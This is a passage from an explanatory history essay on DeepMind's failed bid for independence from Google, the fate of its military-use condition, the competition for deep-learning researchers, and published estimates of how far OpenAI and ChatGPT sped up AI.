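DeepMind's leaders also sought legal independence from Google, an effort Mallaby's history calls Project Mario. Senior managers had been negotiating for years, according to a May 2021 Wall Street Journal article quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). One of their ideas was to use a legal structure common to non-profit groups, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. OpenAI's founders had given much the same reason for starting a non-profit.

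A new legal structure could have done much more than an ethics board. A parent company can ignore a board that only advises its subsidiary, and it can replace the subsidiary's managers. A non-profit DeepMind with its own directors might have been able to refuse Google's instructions. But this was a lot to ask of a company that had bought the laboratory and was still funding it. Mallaby also describes tension around 2017 between Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, Page's successor as Google's chief executive, who was more interested in how AI could soon help the company.

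In April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that Google had called off the talks. Hassabis said on a video call that an ethics board would review DeepMind's research and its applications. Senior Google executives would hold most of the seats, although in 2014 DeepMind's founders had wanted outsiders to oversee Google's use of AGI.

Kirsch quotes Hassabis as saying that he redirected the energy he had put into the "trustless negotiation" into "creating real trust". A trustless arrangement is one that holds even if the parties distrust each other, such as a contract that a court will enforce. Hassabis also said that "safety isn't about governance structures". A chief executive whom Google trusted could influence many decisions that no contract would cover, but Google could also stop listening to him.

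The argument for DeepMind staying in Google was also stronger than Hassabis's critics usually allow. Google had a second AI laboratory, Google Brain, which Jeff Dean had co-founded in 2011. If Project Mario had made DeepMind independent, Google would still have had Brain and a strong reason to build it up. The two laboratories might then have competed even if nobody had founded OpenAI.

### Broken trust, or a company that would not give up control

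People who blame OpenAI can describe this as a betrayal. In their account, Google had accepted outside oversight and Page had come to the first meeting, but then two of the guests, Musk and Hoffman, backed a competitor, after which Google could treat secrecy as a commercial necessity. Others think Google would have kept control regardless, and that the board was a concession it never expected to matter.

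The board's sudden end fits the betrayal explanation better. If Google had only wanted a harmless board, it could have let the board meet once a year and ignored it, which would have looked better than dropping it. But a company that had never wanted oversight would also have welcomed an excuse to end the board.

Several other facts are hard to explain by betrayal. Most of the 19-month wait for a first meeting had passed, and Facebook had already refused the founders' conditions, before Altman proposed OpenAI to Musk. Musk's and Hoffman's conduct was a reason to pick different outsiders, but it doesn't explain why Google later put its own executives on a new board, or why it rejected a non-profit structure, which could have been set up without showing DeepMind's plans to potential competitors.

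OpenAI may still have made the talks harder. By April 2021 it had Microsoft's money and had released GPT-3, so Google had more reason to hold on to DeepMind than in 2015. But ChatGPT was still a year and a half away, and Google would most likely have refused even without OpenAI, though perhaps less firmly. A parent company has much more reason to interfere with a laboratory once its work looks valuable than while it earns nothing. Google would therefore have had the most reason to break any promise of independence as AGI approached, which is when the founders wanted it kept.

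### What DeepMind might have done with a lead

Google could have been careful even if no law required it, and it did move more slowly before a rival was ahead of it. AI companies generally seem to have been cautious about releasing new models before ChatGPT. Google then declared a "code red", according to Nolan (2026) in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. Hassabis told Mallaby "This is wartime" five months after ChatGPT's release.

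In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put Hassabis in charge of both. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as the company's latest move to avoid falling behind. In the company's announcement, *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis gave a second aim, to develop more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". The pressure has continued. In 2026 an engineer told Nolan that they had worked 60-hour weeks for a long time, and that people pushed themselves so hard "because it is a race".

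This is good evidence that competition made Google hurry, but weaker evidence that Google had been slow for the sake of safety. According to Nolan, Google feared that ChatGPT would damage its search business, so it already had a commercial reason not to release a chatbot. Around 2019, DeepMind also underestimated how much models would improve as they got larger, and Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as brute force. A laboratory that holds back because it expects little from a technology may build it quickly once it changes its mind.

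Hassabis probably would have wanted to slow down near the end. He had hoped for a single joint project on safe superintelligence, and he spent years seeking outside checks on his own company. But according to Mallaby, he also wanted to surpass Newton and Einstein in understanding reality. A long pause would have delayed the discovery he had worked towards all his life.

A DeepMind without rivals would very likely have released its systems later than it did. It is much less certain that it would have used a lead of several months to work on safety, because Google's executives would have had the final say, and they never agreed to anything that would have made them wait.

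### The ban on military use

The founders' other condition lasted longer. In 2018, after staff protested against a defence contract called Project Maven, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. The pledge covered all of Google, while the sale condition covered only DeepMind's technology, but it ruled out fewer military uses, since armed forces also use AI for things other than weapons. Google dropped the pledge in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change, according to a former colleague quoted in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*.

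In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. The deal is very hard to reconcile with a ban on all military use of DeepMind's technology, although Google might argue that the ban did not cover models the merged laboratory built. Hassabis has said that DeepMind's principles have not changed.

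One of DeepMind's safety researchers spent months trying to prevent the deal and resigned over it, as he recounts in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026). About 250 colleagues signed his petition asking Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, to resist. The researcher also sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal he had written, with contract terms and ways to oversee how the military used the models. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, but by the researcher's account it led to nothing before Google signed. He isn't a neutral witness, but his account shows what was left of the founders' safeguards. An employee who objected to a military contract had no independent board to appeal to and had to rely on executives being willing to act.

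Google may have feared losing the business to OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, which signed similar deals. But a company in the race could still refuse, as Anthropic did when it would not drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. A single leading laboratory might have had more bargaining power as the only supplier of the best models, but the government could also have put all its pressure on that one company.

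This episode doesn't much help OpenAI's defenders either, because the company they defend as a counterweight to Google accepted much the same terms. Anthropic was the company that held out, and its founders had left OpenAI partly because they thought it had become too commercial.

### Google DeepMind in 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became its chair, and also chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to the memos he and Pichai wrote to staff, published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over day-to-day control and reports to Pichai, but without the title of chief executive. Hassabis wrote that AGI was "close at hand" and that he wanted time to influence what came next. Pichai wrote that Google had to "accelerate all this work".

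Hassabis will have few direct reports, according to NDTV's *Google Names Nobel Laurate Demis Hassabis To New AI Role*. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California and that the laboratory was losing some of its independence. Google denied this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Peers wrote in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that the change meant little, because Kavukcuoglu had already been running the laboratory day to day. If Peers is right, Hassabis had lost much of the influence he had chosen over legal independence before he changed jobs.

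In May 2026 a group of DeepMind's London staff began a campaign for union recognition, seeking a formal say of their own. Nolan calls it the first formal attempt of its kind at a frontier AI laboratory. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Britain's conciliation service.

In a 2026 essay, Hassabis looked to the American government for outside oversight, proposing a standards body for frontier AI modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Laboratories would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and the body could later coordinate a slowdown among laboratories if the danger became serious enough. Nate Soares of Yudkowsky's institute objected, in a reply quoted in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, that the proposal included no plan for what to do once reviewers found a model dangerous.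 Other critics noted that it seemed to exempt models that a company never released and used only to build better ones.

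## Did OpenAI raise the competition for deep-learning researchers?

In 2015 a laboratory's lead depended heavily on who worked there. Sutskever told Musk in February 2016 that "powerful ideas are produced by top people" and that huge computer clusters mattered less (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). If OpenAI hired a few top researchers from Google, it could shrink the lead that might have let DeepMind take its time over safety. It could also make researchers more expensive for everyone, including universities and safety groups, though large companies had begun bidding for them three years before OpenAI was founded.

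### The market before OpenAI

The 2012 auction of Hinton and his two students began when Baidu offered the three $12 million to join the company in Beijing. Hinton turned it down, but he told Metz and colleagues that the offer made him realise "we did not know how much we were worth". He consulted lawyers and decided that the three would sell themselves to the highest bidder.

*The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (Metz, 2021) reports that the sale took place in a hotel room at Lake Tahoe that December. Google won with a bid of $44 million, or almost $15 million per person. Bids were still rising when Hinton and his students stopped the auction because they wanted to work for Google, so price alone didn't decide even this sale. Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, recalled in MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014) that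 the company had also asked Hinton whether he would like to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's.

Few people could do deep-learning research, partly because of the "AI winter" of the 1980s and 1990s. The Economist's *Million-dollar babies* (2016) says that AI got little attention or money during that period. In January 2014 Yoshua Bengio estimated that the world had about 50 experts in deep learning, many of them still graduate students. He thought DeepMind employed about a dozen of them, and that this was the main reason Google had just bought it. If he was right, the reported price of $650 million came to more than $50 million per expert.

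Such estimates depended on who counted as an expert. In Businessweek's *The Race to Buy the Human Brains Behind Deep Learning Machines* (2014), Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, said that Microsoft alone had gone from four full-time deep learning experts to 70 in three years, which is more than Bengio counted worldwide. Lee compared the cost of a top expert to that of a top quarterback prospect. Facebook had set up a group in September 2013 and hired LeCun to run it. So companies were already competing hard for researchers almost two years before OpenAI launched.

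### The offers of late 2015

On 22 November 2015 Brockman sent Musk the offer letter he had been using. The terms were a salary of $175,000, plus 0.25% of each batch of start-ups that Y Combinator took on while the researcher was at OpenAI. Musk preferred a cash bonus that people would earn by staying, which they could choose to take in Y Combinator or possibly SpaceX shares. In his draft of the launch post, he warned candidates that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer".

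On 11 December, the day of the launch, Altman told Musk he had "just got word" that DeepMind would make everyone "massive counteroffers" the next day "to try to kill it". He said DeepMind's people had been "literally cornering" OpenAI's recruits at the field's main conference that week, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The day after the launch, fearing rival bids, OpenAI raised salaries by 57%, giving each member of the founding team another $100,000, and asked each for a personal promise to ignore all counter-offers.

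Sutskever, who worked at Google Brain, was the hardest to recruit and gave his final word only on launch day.

Two months later Brockman asked Musk and Altman for guidance on the next round of hiring. He was offering newcomers $175,000 and an annual bonus of $125,000, which, depending on performance, could fall to nothing or rise well above that amount. They could take the bonus in shares, and he thought Y Combinator's were worth more than they appeared. Nobody could sell them for eight years, so he discounted their value by 20% for each year of waiting. Over eight years, that discount reduces a dollar to about 17 cents, so shares he counted as $125,000 might eventually bring in about $750,000.

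His email of 21 February 2016 also listed what other companies were paying. The table adds the offer that Sutskever described in court ten years later.

| Researcher | Company | Amount per year | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | DeepMind | $250,000 in total | Offer; he thought he could easily get $300,000 |
| Wojciech Zaremba | Facebook | About $1.25 million | Verbal offer, with no letter |
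| Andrew Tulloch | Facebook | $800,000 | Current pay, much of it in shares |
| Ian Goodfellow | Google | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares | Current pay |
| Unnamed | Apple | $550,000 in cash, presumably plus shares | Offers, as Brockman understood them |
| Ilya Sutskever | Google | $6 million | Offer, from his testimony in May 2026 |

*Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) describes the $6 million as a salary, while WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* calls it a compensation offer, which could include shares. Nobody has published the offer, but Brockman's older email makes the amount believable. He worried about what would happen if Google offered Goodfellow "the numbers they threw at Ilya".

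The table also shows that OpenAI did not underpay everyone. Its founding team's new salary of $275,000 was more than DeepMind had offered Schulman, before counting any shares. Joining OpenAI meant a large financial sacrifice mainly for researchers whom Google or Facebook already valued highly.

Tulloch was close to saying yes but worried about taking such a large pay cut, and Brockman asked whether to hold firm. Musk answered within hours: "Let's go higher." Otherwise, he wrote, "we will get whipped by Deepmind". He added that if new hires earned more than existing staff, OpenAI could revisit the existing staff's pay.

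### What OpenAI paid

As a charity, OpenAI had to publish the pay of its best-paid people. The figures below come from its tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, and leave out small benefits. A dash means that year's filing does not list the person.

| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | $1,900,000 | $748,908 | $175,000 |
| Ian Goodfellow | $808,243 | – | – |
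| Pieter Abbeel | $425,000 | $658,077 | – |
| John Schulman | $275,000 | $718,728 | $541,667 |
| Diederik Kingma | $172,917 | $545,833 | $385,128 |
| Greg Brockman | $175,000 | $264,201 | $175,000 |

OpenAI seems to have followed Musk's instruction with Goodfellow by matching his old pay at Google, though Google may have offered him more to stay. Brockman had planned to give him the founding team's terms. According to Siviq, a website that reproduces charities' tax returns, his 2016 pay consisted of a $600,000 bonus and $208,243 in salary, which is about nine months at $275,000 a year. He had been getting exactly $600,000 a year in Google shares.

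Sutskever's $1.9 million included a $1 million bonus. In *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations* (Metz, 2018), he says he turned down offers for "multiple times the dollar amount" he accepted, and that others did the same. Three times $1.9 million is $5.7 million, which fits his later testimony.

Schulman's pay more than doubled in 2017 and Kingma's more than tripled, but both earned less in 2018, when Sutskever and Brockman were each paid $175,000. The filings don't include reasons for these changes. One-off bonuses could account for some of them, but the changes are still evidence against the idea that OpenAI kept raising salaries every year.

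### Why researchers accepted less

OpenAI could hire people for less than Google offered because, according to Metz, it also promised them that it would share much of its work and avoid creating technology that could endanger people. Zaremba later said that the size of the late offers put him off, because companies seemed to be paying as much to stop OpenAI from being founded as to hire him.

Freedom to publish probably attracted researchers less than the chance to help direct a new laboratory with no products to support. Google's researchers already published a great deal, but Google could not as easily offer them that chance. Bengio had valued similar freedom when he stayed at his university. "I just didn't think earning 10 times more will make me happier," he told MIT Technology Review in 2014, adding that as an academic he could choose what to work on.

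But the mission wasn't enough to keep everyone. Goodfellow went back to Google in 2017 after 11 months. Abbeel and two colleagues left to start a robotics company, though Abbeel later returned as a part-time adviser. Karpathy left to run AI at Tesla, with Musk's help.

OpenAI's lawyer pressed Musk on this at the trial, because Musk was on OpenAI's board when Karpathy left. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury also saw an email in which Musk told an executive at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that he had "no problem if you pitch people at OpenAI". Musk replied that people should be free to work where they want. According to Wang, Altman testified that Musk had also "demotivated" key researchers by ranking their accomplishments.

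### Did pay rise across the field?

OpenAI could have affected the labour market by raising pay generally, moving researchers between laboratories, or bringing in people who would otherwise have done something else. These effects could have very different consequences for safety. If Google merely pays the same people more to do the same work, its shareholders bear most of the cost.

The best evidence of a general rise would be yearly records of what companies paid comparable researchers before and after 2015, compared with other programmers' pay. The figures above are only snapshots. Lee was already comparing top researchers to star quarterbacks in 2014. By 2018, according to Metz, specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and shares, and top names could earn millions. Packages for the best-known people reached seven figures in both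 years. These figures give no sign of a jump after OpenAI's launch, but the ranges are too loose to rule one out.

OpenAI was also a small employer, and a charity with a few dozen researchers could hardly set pay for the whole field. It employed 52 people in 2016 and spent $7.06 million on their pay and benefits, according to Siviq. Google had paid more than six times as much in the 2012 auction. OpenAI ended 2016 with under $2 million in cash, not much more than Sutskever's pay for that year. Element AI, a Canadian laboratory, estimated in 2018 that 22,000 people worldwide could do serious AI research, and Metz reported that thousands of companies wanted to work with the technology.

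A small employer can still raise the pay of the people it tries to hire without spending much. Suppose Google would pay up to $3 million a year to keep a researcher whose best other offer is $1 million from Facebook. Google can keep her for slightly more than $1 million. If a new charity then offers her $300,000, and she would give up $1.7 million a year to work on its mission, its offer is worth $2 million to her. Google now has to pay more than $2 million to keep her, even though the charity could not afford that salary.

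Google probably offered Sutskever $6 million a year because it feared losing him to OpenAI, the laboratory he was about to join. Others on OpenAI's list probably received similar offers. These offers would have had a lasting effect on pay only if some people accepted them and stayed, or if colleagues heard about them and asked for more. OpenAI's tax filing may have helped researchers ask for more, since they could cite the $1.9 million it reported for Sutskever.

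Higher pay would have most harmed employers that could not match it. Many of the safety projects that Musk paid for in 2015 ran on about $60,000 a year. In 2018 OpenAI paid Dario Amodei, then one of its research directors, $384,167. A university or small non-profit that wanted someone with his skills had to find one willing to give up most of that pay. But it would have faced almost the same problem if Google and Facebook had been the only companies bidding for researchers.

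### Researchers who changed laboratories

The evidence that OpenAI moved people between laboratories is much stronger, because we know who moved. Sutskever and Goodfellow came from Google. Brockman considered Goodfellow the best person at Google Brain and one of the top two scientists OpenAI did not yet have. The other was Alex Graves, whom he called a "DeepMind loyalist" and apparently did not expect to recruit.

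How much these moves mattered depends on whether Google's research slowed after the researchers left and whether OpenAI achieved things it could not have done without them. Google lost Goodfellow only briefly, kept Hinton, and had far more researchers and computers than OpenAI. OpenAI gained more in proportion to its size. Sutskever led its research for years, and his reputation helped it recruit others. Chris Nicholson, who ran an AI start-up, told Metz that an employer who hires a star is also hiring "everyone they attract".

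Moving talent is therefore the most worrying of the three effects for anyone who thinks a lead helps a laboratory to be careful. Pay can rise without changing which laboratory is ahead, but when a leading researcher leaves the front-runner for a rival, the gap narrows because the front-runner loses expertise and the rival gains it. OpenAI's mission made this easier by attracting researchers it could not have won from Google on pay.

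The effect weakened as computing power came to matter more. In 2016 OpenAI spent about three times as much on people as on cloud computing, its second-largest expense. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. A few excellent researchers could make a new laboratory credible, but it then needed hardware to keep up.

### People who would have done something else

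It is harder to tell how many people entered AI because of OpenAI. The best evidence would come from comparing the careers of its early staff with those of similar people it did not hire, or from surveys asking students why they chose the field. Most of its well-known recruits already had careers in AI, so hiring them did not increase the number of AI researchers.

Researchers who joined OpenAI may still have changed what they worked on. A researcher who left an image-search group to join a laboratory trying to build AGI added to the effort on AGI, even though the total number of deep-learning researchers stayed the same. Abbeel, who took leave from his professorship at Berkeley, would probably have continued his robotics research there, and he soon left OpenAI to do robotics.

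Brockman more clearly came from outside the field. He had run technology at a payments company, and OpenAI gave him a way into AI that Google would have been less likely to offer. Musk wanted more newcomers too. On launch day he urged the team to look for "obviously brilliant" people who had not finished their degrees, and to hire them before they achieved a breakthrough. OpenAI planned to grow from 55 people in July 2017 to 200 by January 2020, according to an email it published.

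Other causes were bringing people into deep learning much faster than OpenAI was. In 2014 Bengio planned to raise his number of graduate students from four to 15, and companies had begun to fund his work because they realised they would soon run out of recruits. Element AI estimated that there were 22,000 capable researchers in 2018, about double its estimate from a year earlier. OpenAI's hiring can explain only a tiny part of that increase. OpenAI may have inspired many more people to enter the field than it employed, especially those who cared about AGI, but their numbers are unknown.

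### Pay in 2026

By 2026 salaries were a poor guide to what OpenAI's leading people earned. Sutskever told the court that his stake in the company was worth about $7 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion*, 2026), which is more than 1,100 times annual pay of $6 million at Google. ProPublica lists his 2023 pay as $300,000, which came from an organisation related to the charity.

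Recruits in 2015 could not have counted on this, but researchers in 2026 know how it turned out for Sutskever and Brockman. Leaving a rich company for a new laboratory with an appealing mission once looked like a financial sacrifice, but it can now look more lucrative than staying. That makes it easier for new start-ups to recruit from Google and OpenAI.

Some of the competition for researchers in 2026 comes directly from the founding of OpenAI in 2015. OpenAI is one of the main employers bidding for them, and two of the others, Anthropic and xAI, grew out of it. Without OpenAI, a researcher who wanted to leave Google might have had fewer places to go.

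Companies pay researchers so much mainly because they expect AI to be enormously valuable, and Google was already paying millions for that reason in 2012. If Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu had been the only bidders, pay would very probably still have risen steeply once AI products began to make large amounts of money. More of it might have come as salary and shares in established companies, and less as multibillion-dollar stakes in new ones.

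## Did OpenAI bring powerful AI forward, and by how much?

The researchers OpenAI recruited later built GPT-2, GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Other laboratories would probably have built similar systems eventually, so OpenAI brought AI forward only by however much longer they would have taken. Published estimates of that difference range from about a week to seven years, partly because some concern a single product and others concern several years of research.

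### The bet on size

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text. OpenAI's researchers bet that a fairly simple model would keep improving if they made it larger and gave it more text and computing power. GPT-3, released in 2020, was more than 100 times as large as GPT-2, released the year before.

According to *Scaling Hypothesis*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, GPT-3's extra size enabled it to do arithmetic, translate and unscramble anagrams after seeing examples, though OpenAI had trained it only to predict words. Mallaby compares GPT-2 to a four-year-old who could barely count to five, and GPT-3 to a nine-year-old. The *Book review* suggests that he chose the most impressive answers.

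In January 2020 OpenAI researchers had published a paper on "scaling laws". They found that a model's errors fell smoothly and predictably as they increased its size, its training text and the computing power they used. If every tenfold increase in computing cut errors by 10%, to use an invented figure, a laboratory that had spent $100,000 on a model could predict that spending $10 million, two tenfold steps, would cut them by 19%. Nobody could predict from this what new abilities the larger model would have, but it made a very expensive experiment look less risky.

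Few others seemed eager to build models on GPT-3's scale. Gwern wrote at the time that GPT-3's announcement appeared to have "sunk almost without a trace". Some months later, a LessWrong commenter noted that nobody had announced a new model of the same general design even as large as Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which was about a tenth of GPT-3's size.

DeepMind was especially unlikely to make the same bet. In its business plan, it dismissed as "mistaken" the idea that "language is intelligence expressed", according to *The Infinity Machine*, an extract from Mallaby's book in UX Magazine. Hassabis told Mallaby that he had doubted language models because he thought a machine could not understand weight, for example, without ever picking anything up. He had also assumed that human behaviour was too varied for any collection of text to cover, but roughly fourteen trillion words from the internet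 turned out to capture most of it.

This is good evidence that OpenAI's bet changed the timing, because Hassabis has little reason to exaggerate his own mistake. It is weaker evidence about the rest of Google, where other researchers worked on language and had far more computers than OpenAI.

### Microsoft's money

Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, $1 billion in 2019, was more than seven times the total donations OpenAI's non-profit ever reported. Metz and colleagues report that Microsoft later invested another $2 billion before ChatGPT's release.

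Microsoft had its own AI researchers, though, and might have spent some of the money on them. Its investment sped up AI only to the extent that OpenAI used the money faster, or on more productive research, than Microsoft would have. OpenAI probably did. Microsoft was already building large language models, such as Turing-NLG, but OpenAI was willing to build a much larger one.

By October 2022, Microsoft was also using the partnership to add OpenAI's technology to online services that millions of people already used, including the Bing search engine. So even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, Microsoft would probably have released a similar chatbot to the public within months.

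### ChatGPT and Google's reaction

ChatGPT let anyone use an improved model from the GPT-3 family for free through a simple chat window. OpenAI trained it partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds they prefer. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020 against the charge that it had sped up AI.

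The timing of ChatGPT's release was partly accidental. Willison (2025) recalls a Forbes report that OpenAI nearly didn't release it. In that report, Brockman said of OpenAI's staff, "None of us were that enamored by it." Altman announced it as "an early demo". In Mallaby's account, OpenAI hurried because of the false rumour about Anthropic. UBS analysts estimated that 100 million people used ChatGPT in January 2023, two months after its launch, and could not recall a consumer internet application growing faster.

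Google rushed out its own chatbot, Bard. Three months after ChatGPT's release, Google's share price was down 11%, according to Metz and colleagues. Hassabis told Mallaby that OpenAI and Microsoft had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn". Mallaby argues that this was when gradual release ended. Until then, a laboratory could keep a chatbot to itself for another year and lose little, but once consumers had taken to ChatGPT, a laboratory that waited would lose users to OpenAI, and investors would notice.

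Mallaby spent over thirty hours talking to Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, and may have absorbed some of his resentment. But Google's rush to release Bard and its merger of DeepMind with Google Brain soon afterwards fit Mallaby's account.

Releasing a system sooner speeds up AI research only if the release attracts money and people or makes laboratories hurry their next system. If Google already had a chatbot in the laboratory and ChatGPT led it to release that chatbot a year early, the release alone would not make the technology more advanced.

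Investors did put money into AI companies after ChatGPT's success. Fortune reported a valuation of $29 billion for OpenAI soon afterward, and Metz and colleagues put it at more than $80 billion by December 2023. That year, Amazon agreed to invest $4 billion in Anthropic, and Google agreed to invest $2 billion.

ChatGPT may have had a similar effect in China. In a 2023 Effective Altruism Forum discussion, Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, a commenter called ChatGPT "a very compelling proof-of-concept to pour money into AI". The commenter cited a Peking University professor who had just told a Communist Party conference that China needed to go all in to beat America to AGI. But Musk was already worrying about China's AI plans in 2017, so ChatGPT can't have started them.

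### What Google already had

OpenAI also relied on Google's research. All the GPT models use the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. It relates each word in a passage directly to the others and can process many words at once. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* credits Alec Radford at OpenAI with first training transformers to predict large amounts of text, but calls this "a natural thing to do with them". If so, someone else would probably have done it fairly soon.

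Google also had an unreleased chatbot, LaMDA. *What Was ChatGPT?* recounts that, months before ChatGPT came out, the press reported that a Google employee believed LaMDA was capable of sentient thought. Anthropic had a similar product. Hassabis has since said in an interview that every major laboratory had an equivalent system at the time and that OpenAI simply released one first, though his account also gives DeepMind an excuse for having been slower.

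These systems are good evidence that ChatGPT advanced the technology only a little. They are much weaker evidence that the same was true of GPT-3, which had been public for two years by then. Google and Anthropic may have built large chatbots because GPT-3 had shown that larger models performed better, and Anthropic's founders had built GPT-3.

Cheaper chips also limit how long the others could have taken. If the cost of computing halved every two years, for example, a model that cost $10 million in 2020 would cost $2.5 million in 2024 and about $600,000 in 2028. Eventually a sceptical laboratory could have trained one out of curiosity. Data was also becoming more plentiful, because people kept adding text to the internet whatever OpenAI did.

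### Published estimates

Christiano gave the lowest estimate, that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. A critic had suggested that ChatGPT, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so the extra money would be an increase of 2–5%. Even if progress rose in proportion to spending, a 5% increase for one year would gain only about two and a half weeks. Christiano expected less than that from the money alone, because extra spending brings diminishing returns, but his estimate also allowed for other effects.

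The critic thought 8 to 16 weeks was more likely, arguing that much of the new money would go directly to AGI work and that there was a small chance of a very large effect on the race. Christiano had a personal stake in the question, since ChatGPT used the method he had worked on.

Both made their guesses in early 2023, and $10 billion now looks low. Meta and Google alone planned to spend up to $140 billion on AI in 2025. If ChatGPT was responsible for even a tenth of that, it added $14 billion that year.

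The larger estimates cover more than ChatGPT's release. In a discussion of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum guessed that people who joined OpenAI for altruistic reasons, such as concern about AI risk, had brought AI forward by six months to three years. The commenter gave no calculation and admitted that most people they talked to would give a lower figure. The commenter also thought the grant money itself had a tiny effect by comparison.

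Another commenter on LessWrong estimated that something like ChatGPT would have been built three to seven years later if OpenAI had neither turned GPT-2 into GPT-3 nor invested in RLHF. The commenter called this "just my eyeballing", but reasoned that few organisations were in a position to make either bet and that fewer would have done so soon.

| Source | What would not have happened | Estimated delay | How the figure was reached |
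|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | ChatGPT's release | 1–4 weeks | Share of total investment, plus a judgment about other effects |
| Christiano's critic | ChatGPT's release | 8–16 weeks | The same, with more weight on money for AGI and on the race |
| LessWrong commenter | OpenAI's chatbot releases | About 6 months, until Google and others released theirs | Judgment |
| Effective Altruism Forum commenter | Altruistically motivated people's work at OpenAI | 6 months–3 years | Judgment |
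| Another LessWrong commenter | OpenAI's bets on GPT-3 and RLHF | 3–7 years, until something like ChatGPT | Judgment about who else would have tried |

The estimates of six months and of three to seven years are for products, and the others are for AGI or advanced AI generally. A chatbot that arrives a year early could bring AGI forward by less than a year, because the hard problems that remain may take just as long to solve, or by more than a year, if it attracts investment and helps researchers write code. None of the five figures comes from a careful study.

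Changes in forecasts are also a poor measure of how much OpenAI sped up AI. Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, noted that the forecasting site Metaculus had moved its expected date for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031 within a year or so. He suspected that the forecasters had overreacted. They would also have moved the date if they had learned that AI was easier than they thought, even if nobody had sped it up.

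The evidence suggests that GPT-3 sped up AI more than ChatGPT did. DeepMind's doubts and the lack of imitators in 2020 suggest that OpenAI brought large language models forward by at least a year, and perhaps two or three. Seven years seems too long, because Google had already invented the transformer and computing was getting cheaper. ChatGPT's release probably added months at most to this speedup, though its effect on investment may still be growing.

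### From OpenAI's effect to the technologists' effect

OpenAI might have existed even if technologists had not feared AI, so not all of its effect can be attributed to their fear. The expected number of months by which the fear brought powerful AI forward is the chance that OpenAI would not have existed without it, multiplied by the number of months OpenAI brought powerful AI forward. With illustrative figures of 60% and 12 months, the result is 7.2 months. The table shows how the result changes as both figures vary.

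| Chance that fear of AI was necessary to OpenAI | OpenAI advanced AI by 1 month | By 12 months | By 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 months | 3.6 months | 10.8 months |
| 60% | 0.6 months | 7.2 months | 21.6 months |
| 90% | 0.9 months | 10.8 months | 32.4 months |

The answer triples from the top row to the bottom and grows by a factor of 36 from the left column to the right. The emails and Musk's donations make it very likely that OpenAI would not have started in 2015 without the fear, so the bottom row is the most realistic. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about how far OpenAI brought powerful AI forward.

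Suppose that without OpenAI another laboratory would have started in 2018 and recovered 24 of the 36 months. OpenAI's effect is then 12 months. That figure already accounts for the replacement, so also lowering the 90% because another laboratory would have appeared would count the replacement twice.

### Is earlier worse?

Calling those months "lost" assumes that it is better for powerful AI to arrive later. The usual reason, as Alexander explained, is that speeding up AI can "burn timeline", or use up the time researchers have to learn how to control it. If superintelligence arrives in 2031 instead of 2043, researchers in 2023 have eight years instead of twenty. Even a harmless chatbot can do damage by shortening that time. Hiring more researchers makes up for only part of the loss, because some experiments can't begin until others have finished.

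OpenAI answered in 2023 that people adapt better to a series of gradually improving systems than to one sudden arrival. Alexander replied that this was an argument for releasing a system, then waiting until society had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could before releasing the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and helped Microsoft launch a Bing chatbot in February 2023, and it was about to announce GPT-4.

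A better argument for moving early, from LessWrong's 2020 debate, is that AI might leap ahead if nobody built large models until much later. Using up the available computing power along the way makes such a leap less likely, because researchers then have to wait for more chips before each advance. Alexander, who set out this argument before rejecting it, pointed out that a company that has just spent $100 million on computers needs time to find $1 billion for the next set, and that others will notice when it does.

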